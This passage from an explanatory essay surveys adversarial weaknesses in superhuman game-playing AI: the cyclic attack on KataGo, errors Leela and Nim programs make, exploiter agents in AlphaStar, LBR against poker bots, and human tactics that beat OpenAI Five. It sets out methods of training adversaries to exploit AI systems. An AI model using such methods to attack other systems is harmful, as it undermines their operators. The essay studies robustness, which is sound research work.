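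KataGo's developers have continued their repairs since the networks of 2024. In April 2025, they warned that a network competitive players had fine-tuned for strength might lag behind on fixes for particular blind spots and misjudged positions, because training on these was still under way. They were evidently still working on separate faults and did not expect one change to fix them all. On the same page, they said that Go networks in general are weaker than usual with very large groups and in capturing races, where two groups can each survive only by capturing the other. The cyclic attack involves both very large groups and capturing races.

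A network could lose its repairs and still keep its rating. KataGo rates its networks by their games against one another. It includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them plays to build rings.

In early July 2026, the strongest network on that list was still convolutional. Later that summer, KataGo released transformer networks, which its developers describe as generally much stronger than the previous design for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, switched to the strongest of them within about a week and reported significantly better analysis at almost the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

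These are claims about average-case performance. The older experiments are a poor basis for predicting whether the new networks would withstand an adversary. The transformer that lost to the cyclic attack in 2024 had far less training than KataGo and was weaker than a convolutional engine given the same computation per move, whereas the new networks are stronger. Fewer misreadings in ordinary fights may or may not mean fewer misreadings of rings, and the ring-trained networks of 2023 and 2024 looked safe until someone trained an adversary against them.

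## Errors that appear without an opponent: solved positions, consistency tests and altered games

Training an adversary against every new network takes a lot of computation, and a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the network is robust. Researchers have also found errors without training an adversary, by comparing a program's moves with known right answers, by checking whether its evaluations are consistent with one another, and by changing the game slightly.

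Such an error is stronger evidence of poor worst-case performance if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss than if the position is still won afterward. A program may score poorly in an altered game only because it never trained on that game.

### Go endgames with exact solutions

Nobody can compute perfect play for a whole game of Go, but a solver can compute it for some endgames, even ones that last more than 60 moves. When safe stones separate the remaining fights, the solver can analyse each area on its own and combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo with such a solver on 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game.

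A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58 per cent of these problems without search and in 74 per cent with 100 visits. With 100 visits, it also chose correctly in 98 per cent of 126 positions that arose when the solver played out slightly modified versions of nine of the problems. These positions have fewer contested points and often several winning moves.

Husna and Müller then had KataGo play games from these positions against the solver, using 500 visits a move. It kept the win in 90.8 per cent of the games. A player who rarely makes mistakes can still lose a fair number of games when the opponent punishes every one. For example, a player who gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will get through ten moves without a mistake in only 90 per cent of games.

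Other inaccuracies do not change KataGo's result. The solver ranks moves by incentive, which measures how much a move improves the position. In 345 positions from an easier set, one incentive was better than all the others. KataGo found a move with that incentive only 74 per cent of the time, but it played a move that kept the best possible result in all 345. It seems to look for any winning move, whether or not that move is the most valuable. The same tendency loses games when only one move wins. Husna and Müller observe that KataGo often makes a simple capture when a move elsewhere is worth slightly more.

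More search did not reliably correct errors that lost the game. As the researchers raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo chose three different losing moves in different searches, and after 25,600 visits it spent nearly all its search effort on one of them. In another, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one.

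These errors are much smaller than the ones the cyclic attack exploits. They decide the game only because the problems leave a margin of half a point, and an opponent would have to play the endgame very precisely to profit from them.

Endgame tables are databases that give the exact answer for every chess position with only a few pieces left. Haque, Wei and Müller used them to test Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. According to Husna and Müller's summary of the results, more training and deeper search both helped a great deal. In some positions, though, the network's first choice was right and a small search replaced it with a wrong move. Even with deep search, the strongest network was still far from solving some difficult five-piece endings.

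Exact answers can also show that a program is weaker than people thought. Marvin and Softwari were the top programs at Awari, a board game about capturing seeds, and people assumed they were almost perfect. When Romein and Bal solved the game in 2002, their database showed that the two programs had chosen a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases. These figures do not show how many of the mistakes changed the result of a game.

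### Nim, a game with a short rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short rule determines who is winning. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, and any column has an odd number of 1s, the player to move can force a win by making every column even. Any reply then makes at least one column odd again.

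Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The eights, twos and ones columns are odd. Only the heap of nine has a 1 in the eights column, so the winning move must come from that heap. Changing its digits in the three odd columns turns 1001 into 0010, which is two. The only winning move is therefore to take seven counters.

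In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and gave it this position. Its policy network assigned a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight counters, which leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 1. The opponent can then remove the heap of three, leaving two pairs of equal heaps, and win by copying each later move in the matching heap.

The program still missed the winning move after more than four million simulations. Judging by the visit shares that Zhou and Riis report, the search had tried this move once after 65,536 simulations and only about nine times after four million. The search rarely tried the move because the policy network gave it a low probability, and the value network presumably also misjudged the resulting position.

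The program trained from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the first player can reach this position in one move by taking two counters from the heap of seven. But the trained program gives a probability of 97.9 per cent to the correct opening move, which removes the heap of nine, so by the end of training it would rarely have met this position in self-play. An opponent who mistakenly opens by taking the two counters can still win, because the program fails to exploit the mistake.

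Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who gets the best result from the normal starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can steer the game towards familiar positions, so its errors in other positions may never appear. Their program came closer to being a champion than an expert, but on larger boards it was neither. Its value network identified the winning side in about 90 per cent of positions with five heaps, just over 60 per cent with six, and about 50 per cent with seven, which is no better than chance. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, so a program could solve it by working through each one once. Yet more than four million simulations from the starting position did not identify any of the three winning moves.

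Zhou and Riis's explanation is that Nim depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. If one heap is hidden, the others may give no clue about who is winning. In Go or chess, half the board usually still gives some clue, and a network can build on these partial clues.

Two control experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for every position, the policy for five heaps became about twice as accurate. They also gave each player separate heaps, which makes taking one counter at a time the best strategy, and the original networks learned this within ten rounds of training. The first experiment is less clear, because the table of values was hardly more accurate than the value network. Zhou and Riis used a single type of network, which is sensitive to the order of the heaps even though the order doesn't matter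 in Nim, and they did not try every training setting.

The results also depend on the network's input. Riis has since worked on networks that receive the previous position as well as the current one. According to the web page *NIM*, such a network can learn how to restore the balance after the opponent's move, while one that receives only the current heaps stays near chance. The Nim results are therefore evidence that self-play with a standard network can fail to find a simple rule. Because anyone who knows the rule beats the program, they are not an example of a superhuman player with a hidden weakness.

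Zhou and Riis describe a position in which White can force checkmate in five moves, taken from a game between Leela and Stockfish, both superhuman chess engines. Leela examined more than a million positions without finding the mate. The search method of traditional chess engines would typically find it almost at once.

### Evaluations that contradict each other

The correct evaluation of most chess positions is unknown, but some pairs of positions must have the same one. If an engine evaluates two such positions very differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela this way with 400 search steps per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. Leela's evaluation is its expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

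They used four checks. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation if castling is impossible and there are no pawns, which move in only one direction. Swapping the two sides' pieces should not change the prospects of the player to move. When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation. And if the engine's recommended move is the best one, playing it should leave the evaluation almost unchanged.

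| Check | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The small differences are probably harmless in most cases, because an engine can misjudge its advantage slightly and still play the right move. The large ones are rare, but 0.03 per cent of 400,000 is still about 120 positions, all from real games. A large difference can expose a losing move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because White could then force checkmate.

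The researchers found more of the large failures when they searched for them deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly modifies and combines the positions that have produced the largest contradictions so far. With the engine at 1,600 search steps, the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. These were artificial positions without pawns, which seldom arise in serious games, so a failure in one is less likely to lose the engine a game than a failure in a position taken from play.

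More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Search seems to have helped Stockfish more. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond Accuracy* that Méndez and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in Stockfish, and that Martin and colleagues reproduced them at the original, fairly shallow depth. Deeper search made the engine much more consistent, and Martin and colleagues reported that each position had a depth beyond which the contradictions disappeared.

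A consistent engine can still be wrong. One that rated every chess position as exactly equal would pass all four checks without distinguishing won positions from lost ones. KataGo could likewise misjudge a circular group the same way on the original board and a rotated one. Consistency checks can prove that an error exists without an expert or an exact solver, but they only find errors that differ between the paired positions.

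### Solutions that Leela's last layer drops

A network can give a wrong answer even after working out the right one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the policy network of a 15-layer version of Leela. They applied the network's final stage, which turns its internal numbers into move probabilities, to the numbers from each earlier layer. This shows which move the network would rate highest if its calculation stopped at that layer.

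In many chess puzzles, an earlier layer of the network ranked the correct move first, but the final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Nearly half end in checkmate, and 87 per cent have a solution that involves a sacrifice, where the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the late layers bias the network towards safe play, which is sensible in most games but a mistake when a sacrifice wins.

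To test whether a preference for safety contributes to the errors, the researchers adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The experiment is good evidence that the preference does contribute, though the researchers ran it on only one network and have not worked out how the network implements the preference. Removing the last layer would not be a good fix, because the full network was about 600 Elo points stronger than the network without it.

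When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in self-play training, the most visited move was correct in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Search probably succeeded because the value network was right where the policy network was wrong. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the value network rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy network's choice. This gave the search a reliable signal once it tried the correct move. KataGo's search has no such signal with circular groups, because its value network also misjudges them. Forgotten solutions lose games for someone who plays the policy network's first choice without search, but for the full engine they mostly mean extra computation.

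### Altered Atari games

Researchers have long trained agents on Atari 2600 video games, and by 2020 programs had exceeded human scores on every game in the standard set. Researchers normally test an agent on the same game it trained on. In 2018 Farebrother, Machado and Bowling showed that agents trained with the DQN method performed poorly on more complicated versions of their games, though a harder game can lower any player's score.

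Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore mostly made the games easier. They overwrote values in the console's memory during play. They stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. Some changes were only visual, such as different colours.

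Their example from Pong shows how an agent can score well for the wrong reason. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the agent can use the paddle's height to locate the ball. Earlier research had found that trained agents rely on this. In the altered version, the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is as easy to see as before, but the clue is gone and performance drops. Nobody would notice this reliance in ordinary Pong, where the clue is always available.

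About 130 people took part in a comparison with AI agents on 15 games, each with one altered version. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two. The larger fall was in Ms Pac-Man, where the researchers had changed the maze. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and did badly on most of the altered ones. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped well with new colours but did badly after most changes to the gameplay.

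The test could be called unfair because the agents trained on one game and were tested on another. A low score may show only that they were not trained for the altered game. Blüml and colleagues reply that people manage such changes without special training, and that removing every danger from a game should not make it harder for a player who has understood it.

The reply is reasonable, but the comparison favours people. They had already practised for about half an hour, and they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents could not. The researchers also picked versions that most agents played badly and that they expected people to play well. The 15 games therefore show that such failures exist, but not how common they are across all possible changes. In a wider test on about 30 altered versions, IMPALA still averaged above expert human level.

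Whether the objection succeeds depends on the claim being tested. Cars never stop in the original Freeway, so an agent's failure when they are stopped is not evidence of poor worst-case performance in that game. It is, however, evidence against concluding from a high score that the agent has learned how to cross a road. The objection does not apply to KataGo's defeats by the cyclic attack, because they happened on an ordinary board under rules it had trained on.

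## Poker, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Stratego: agents trained or tested against best responses

KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, and its developers started training it against attacks only after researchers had found one. In some other games, developers aimed for good worst-case play from the start. They used algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium, or trained extra agents solely to expose the main agent's weaknesses. It is hard to tell from win rates alone whether these methods work better than plain self-play. Researchers have tested worst-case play far more thoroughly in poker than in most other games.

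### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker has the strongest guarantees. Many of the best programs build on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). Like fictitious play, CFR has two players play the same game repeatedly and produces each player's average strategy across the rounds. Fictitious play computes a complete best response in each round, while CFR makes a small adjustment at every decision point. A decision point in poker is defined by what a player knows on their turn, which is their own cards, any shared cards and the betting so far.

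After each round, CFR calculates how much each action would have earned at a decision point and subtracts what the player's current strategy earned there. The running total of these differences is the action's regret. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regret. Suppose the current strategy earns 1 chip on average, while folding would have earned 0, calling 3 and raising 2. The regrets are then −1, 2 and 1, so the player will next call two thirds of the time, raise one third of the time and never fold.

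CFR weights each difference by the probability of reaching the decision point if the player had been trying to get there, hence the name "counterfactual". The player therefore keeps learning about situations that their current strategy avoids, which ordinary self-play does not ensure.

A player's overall regret is how much more they would have earned per round by using the best single strategy throughout. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that after T rounds of CFR it is at most

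Δ · D · √A / √T

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, D is the number of the player's decision points and A is the largest number of actions at any of them.

Low regret implies low exploitability. Suppose both players have an overall regret of at most ε and the first player has earned u per round. The second player could have earned at most ε more with any fixed strategy, so the first player's average strategy earns at least u − ε against every opponent. Similarly, the first player could have earned at most u + ε against the second player's average strategy, so perfect play is worth at most u + ε to the first player. The exploitability of the first player's average strategy is therefore at most 2ε.

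Making CFR's bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds in any game, while doing the same for the classical fictitious play bound takes 10,000 times as many in rock-paper-scissors. CFR's bound also depends on the number of decision points, which is far smaller than the number of complete strategies.

In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues used a faster variant of CFR on two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet. They reported in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* that a best response could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from their program. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. They calculated this exactly for the full game, so no opponent can do better.

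No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has about 10^160 decision points, too many for CFR to visit. Developers therefore solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the allowed sizes. CFR's guarantee applies only to the simplified game, and an opponent in the real game can exploit anything the simplification left out.

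### Local best response

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017), Lisý and Bowling measured how much this matters. An exact best response is intractable in large games, as Timbers and colleagues note, so Lisý and Bowling designed a simple opponent called local best response (LBR).

LBR needs access to the victim's strategy for every hand the victim might hold. It uses this strategy and the victim's actions so far to calculate the probability of each hand. It then estimates its winnings from folding, calling or making one of several bets. These estimates assume no further betting after LBR's move, but allow for the chance that a bet makes the victim fold. LBR takes the action with the highest estimate and repeats the calculation on its next turn. It does not plan ahead, so a true best response could usually win more. But LBR is a legal strategy, so its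 average winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

Strong programs from the annual computer poker competition lost more than three big blinds a hand to LBR, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75, the average of the small blind (half a big blind) and the big blind. This weakness had not shown up in the programs' matches against one another, presumably because they had all solved similar simplified games and seldom put each other in situations those games left out.

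Two programs from about the same time reduced their dependence on a fixed simplification by computing new strategies during play. DeepStack, which Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues presented in 2017, re-solves part of the game at each decision, starting from the actual situation and bet size. It looks a limited distance ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions beyond. Moravčík and colleagues proved that its exploitability stays below a bound that shrinks as the network's errors get smaller and the number of CFR rounds grows. Nobody knows the network's largest error in the full game, so the bound has no known numerical value. However, LBR did not beat DeepStack with any of the settings the researchers tried.

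LBR's failure is good evidence that DeepStack does not have the same large weakness as the older programs. It is weaker evidence of low exploitability in general, because LBR can miss any weakness that takes planning to exploit.

Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, started with a strategy from a solved, simplified version of the game and worked out a more detailed one as each hand progressed, using a method meant to ensure that the new strategy was no more exploitable than the original. In January 2017, it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. In the evenings, the professionals compared notes and looked for weaknesses. Overnight, Libratus computed responses to bet sizes they had used that were missing from its original strategy. The professionals were therefore trying to exploit a program that changed between sessions,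 whereas researchers attacked frozen copies of KataGo.

### What equilibrium play gives up

Equilibrium play wins less from weak opponents than play that exploits their mistakes. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) tried to win more from such opponents with a poker agent that adapts to each opponent using a record of the hands they have already played. The agent trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider collection of its past versions, and hand-coded opponents with typical human faults, such as betting too aggressively.

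In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from the weak opponents it had trained against, compared with about 0.5 for an agent trained only against strong earlier versions. It also did better than that agent against weak opponents it had not trained against. Murgoci and colleagues report that these gains did not make it perform worse against equilibrium opponents.

That result alone does not establish low exploitability, since a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an equilibrium opponent. Adapting may also make an agent exploitable in a new way, since an opponent could play badly on purpose for a while and then take advantage of the agent's adjustment.

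### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with most of the map hidden. An army that beats one kind of opponent often loses to another, so an agent that trains only against itself risks cycling through strategies without improving overall. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league of agents.

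The main agents, which DeepMind intended to use against people, played partly against themselves and partly against saved versions of all the agents in the league. They most often faced the opponents that were hardest for them to beat. If a main agent beats an opponent in a fraction w of games, the chance of choosing that opponent is proportional to (1 − w)^p, where p is a constant. With p = 2, an opponent that beats the main agent in half their games is chosen 25 times as often as one that beats it in a tenth of them.

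Other agents existed only to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents and did not need to play well against anyone else. League exploiters looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole. The league saved copies of these agents, so the main agents had to keep beating strategies that had once worked against them. Main exploiters were also periodically reset to the network that imitated human play, which encouraged them to find a new weakness instead of refining the last one.

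Smaller experiments with parts of the league removed give the most direct comparison with plain self-play. Agents trained by self-play alone reached an Elo rating of about 1,520, and agents that also played against past versions reached about 1,540. Despite the similar ratings, the self-play agents won only about 46 per cent of games against the past version that was hardest for them, compared with about 71 per cent for the agents that had also played against past versions. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to about 1,820, so in this game training against exploiters improved ordinary strength too.

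Vinyals and colleagues also found that the exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. They took this as a sign of growing robustness, and the main agents did improve against a separate set of test opponents. The exploiters' decline should still be interpreted with caution, since some adversaries in the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go failed only because their own training had got stuck.

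AlphaStar's final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players on the game's official server. It played there under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to study it. The professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz did have that chance with an earlier version. In January 2019, after losing 5–0 to AlphaStar, he beat a newer version than the one he had lost to in a live game. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and withdrew them when its army came back to defend. AlphaStar kept marching its whole army back and forth, which gave him time to build a stronger force. That version was less developed than the final one, so the game does not measure how well the final league worked.

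### OpenAI Five's public matches

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one hero. OpenAI Five learned mostly by playing against its current version, with about a fifth of its games against past versions. Its training used no dedicated exploiters. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none in a restricted version with 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

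From 18 to 21 April, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it won 7,215 games and lost 42, or 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. However, in 3,140 of the wins the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without these, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0 per cent. By either figure, OpenAI Five was clearly far stronger than the average team it met.

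Some teams beat OpenAI Five more often than others, and one reportedly won ten games in a row. If every team had a 1 per cent chance of winning each game, the probability of winning ten given games in a row would be one in 10^20, so that team had evidently found a repeatable way to win. Players' accounts of the winning games describe avoiding large fights, in which OpenAI Five excelled, and attacking several undefended parts of the map at once. Heroes that can turn invisible also helped. These accounts are informal, and nobody seems to have measured how often this strategy wins.

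OpenAI had seen this before with a simpler, one-on-one Dota 2 bot. It beat top professionals in 2017, but visitors to a tournament soon found ways to defeat it. One was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers on the bot's side into chasing the player around the map. The bot did not respond sensibly, and its defences eventually fell without a direct fight. Like the cyclic attack in Go, this plan makes little sense against a competent human and is easy to understand once explained.

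Four days of public play can reveal weaknesses that matches against champions miss, because thousands of teams try different ideas and some return to use what they have learned. But the search is haphazard, because most of the teams were presumably trying to play well rather than to find weaknesses. A strategy that needs long practice would also probably not have appeared in that time.

### Equilibrium methods in Stratego

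In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. Poker methods such as DeepStack's track every hand a player could hold, and there are only 1,326 in Texas hold'em. Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. More generally, Li and colleagues say that methods designed to minimise exploitability typically do not scale to games with very complicated sets of actions.

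DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play with a change to the rewards that stops the players' strategies from circling around an equilibrium. In outline, the first player's reward becomes

r − η log(π₁(a) / ρ₁(a)) + η log(π₂(b) / ρ₂(b))

where r is the normal reward, π₁ and π₂ are the players' current strategies, a and b are their actions, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are fixed reference strategies and η sets the strength of the change. A player thus pays a penalty for making an action more likely than it is in the reference strategy, and the opponent receives that penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum. With exact calculations, the strategies settle at a single point in this modified game. That point becomes the new reference, and the process starts again. The sequence of points approaches an equilibrium of the original game.

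The proof assumes exact calculations, which a neural network trained on sampled games cannot provide. So although DeepNash's training aims at an equilibrium, there is no known bound on its exploitability in full Stratego. The published evidence for its strength comes from games against people and other programs, and none of those programs was trained specifically to beat it.

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) announced in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that the game "has now been mastered". Their program, DeepNash, had won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues dispute that these games show mastery. They point out that most strong players had already left the site, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.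 In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the top players who tried it beat it.

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, is much stronger. It also learns through self-play with a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy, but it starts with a strong penalty and large learning steps and gradually reduces both. They found that reducing the penalty too quickly sped up early progress but left the program too predictable and often easy to exploit. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

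Before each move, Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces many times, plays each possible move forward with its own network on both sides, and adjusts its strategy according to the results. With the normal limit on how far the search could depart from the network's strategy, search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218. Without that limit, search lowered it to 1733. According to Sokota and colleagues, the search was exploiting peculiarities of its own network that other opponents did not share. In Go, too, copies of one network are a poor model of other players.

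Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and received extra money for every win or draw. This makes the match a better test of worst-case play than DeepNash's anonymous games. He had even more opportunity to look for weaknesses in a further 100 games of Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side. In the first 50, he played the network without search and lost 26, won 21 and drew 3. In the next 50, he played the version with search and lost 31 and won only 14, although both versions arranged their pieces the same way.

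These results are impressive, but Niemeijer had to find any weakness by himself. In Go, people learned to beat the engines reliably only with the help of a trained adversary. The reported tests of Ataraxos against people and existing programs do not include such an adversary.

### The 2026 exploitability studies

Researchers designed the card game Legends of Code and Magic for competitions between programs. Its 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses each move with a neural network, without search. Its developers trained it with a version of fictitious play, which prepares an agent for earlier opponents as well as the latest one. In 2024 Haluška and Schmid nevertheless trained an attacker that beat ByteRL in about 90 per cent of games.

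In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) repeated this attack and then tried it on agents that use search. These agents guess the opponent's hidden cards several times, evaluate their possible turns against each guess and choose the turn with the best average. The method has a known theoretical flaw because it evaluates each guess as if the hidden cards were visible, so one might expect it to make an agent stronger in ordinary play but easier to exploit.

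| Defending agent | Attacker's win rate at the end of training | Attacker's highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 guesses | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 guesses | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Rubin concludes that agents of nearly equal strength differed by 28 percentage points against a best-response learner, but strength and robustness were measured with different search agents. The one that scored 50.5 per cent against ByteRL used 64 guesses and knew nothing about the opponent's deck, while the one that held the attacker to 61.9 per cent used 16 guesses and knew every card in the opponent's deck. A search agent with that knowledge scored 59.6 per cent against ByteRL in ordinary play, an advantage of about 70 Elo points. Even the more vulnerable search agent reduced the attacker's advantage by about 240 Elo points, so greater ordinary strength probably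 explains only part of the difference.

Rubin ran each attack only once, which makes the difference between the two search agents hard to interpret. He also did not attack the version that beat ByteRL under competition conditions, where it won 51.35 per cent of 10,000 games. Still, the result is consistent with the evidence from poker and Go that calculation during play can correct some of a network's mistakes.

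Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods of training agents for a fighting game, including leagues and population methods. A population method keeps a growing collection of strategies and trains each new one to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. Leagues and populations made the agents less exploitable, but people could still beat them with simple tactics. The opponents in a league or population come from the same learning process, so they may never try tactics that a person would quickly think of.

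Plain self-play has meanwhile produced another agent with a strong record. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play Generals.io, an online game in which two armies fight on a partly hidden map. In training, the network played only against its current self, with no league or store of past opponents. Over two months it came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two top-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

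The network that Straka and colleagues used against people was a running average of the networks from roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They suggest that this average may retain good responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets, much as averaging over past play helps in fictitious play. The averaged network was usually stronger than the latest one, by 65 Elo points on average after the early stages of training. This gain in ordinary strength does not show whether the averaged network is harder to exploit.

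Straka and colleagues base their claim that the agent is superhuman on its rankings, ratings and results against the best players, not on a test of exploitability. One human played it 256 times and won only 26 per cent of games, which suggests that it has no weakness a top player can easily learn to use. But the players were competing on a public ladder, and self-play can produce exploitable strategies in this game. The developers of the agent's predecessor reported that without extra rewards for good positions, training led to an overly aggressive strategy that was easy to exploit.

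### Guarantees, lower bounds and records

The kinds of evidence about these agents differ more than the labels "superhuman" and "expert" suggest. In the table, exploitability figures without a unit use the same scale as the earlier Go figures, which has a maximum of 0.5.

| Program | Game | Main evidence about worst-case play |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling and colleagues' program | Limit hold'em | Exact exploitability, below 0.001 big blinds a hand |
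| DeepStack | No-limit hold'em | Guarantee that depends on unknown network errors; LBR could not beat it |
| Older competition programs | No-limit hold'em | Exploitability of at least 3 big blinds a hand |
| KataGo, 2022 | Go | Exploitability of at least 0.47 |
| ByteRL | Legends of Code and Magic | Exploitability of about 0.40 or more |
| Rubin's two search agents | Legends of Code and Magic | Exploitability of about 0.12 and 0.19 or more |
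| Libratus | No-limit hold'em | Win over professionals who looked for weaknesses |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Tests against agents from its own project; ranking against people |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Public record, with some repeatable defeats |
| DeepNash | Stratego | Record against people and programs |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Record against people and programs, including a champion who could adapt |
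| Straka and colleagues' agent | Generals.io | Record against people and programs |

A program with a known lower bound on its exploitability is not necessarily more exploitable than one without. KataGo's lower bound is high partly because researchers used a lot of computation to attack it. Niemeijer scored 15 per cent against Ataraxos, counting draws as half, which gives no positive lower bound. Before the attacks, no human's score against KataGo gave one either.

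DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so nobody can now run the missing test on it. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent are easier to study, since their developers have published the code and training is fairly cheap. The cyclic attack on KataGo used about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. An attack on Ataraxos that used the same share of its training computation would cost little more than $1,000.

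## Whether the result carries over to language models and AI agents

KataGo is far more capable at Go than any human, but when attacked it made mistakes that a beginner would avoid. Before these attacks, many people expected AI systems to stop failing in simple ways once they became capable enough. Gleave, McLean and colleagues illustrate this expectation with image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Researchers had known for nearly a decade that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer, but it seemed reasonable to suppose that such changes would not cause errors in a classifier as capable as a human.

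Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* raised the question of whether more general AI systems have similar weaknesses. The question now mainly concerns language models, which learn to write by predicting text, and agents, which are language models that can also act, for example by browsing the web or sending email. The Go results apply to these systems only by analogy, and the analogy is most informative if robustness is easier to achieve in Go than in ordinary life.

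### The argument from the favourable case

The reasons that Tseng and colleagues give for calling Go a favourable case amount roughly to the following argument:

1. Go has exact rules, and every game has a definite result.
2. On each turn, an adversary can choose only among a few hundred legal moves.
3. An engine trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it.
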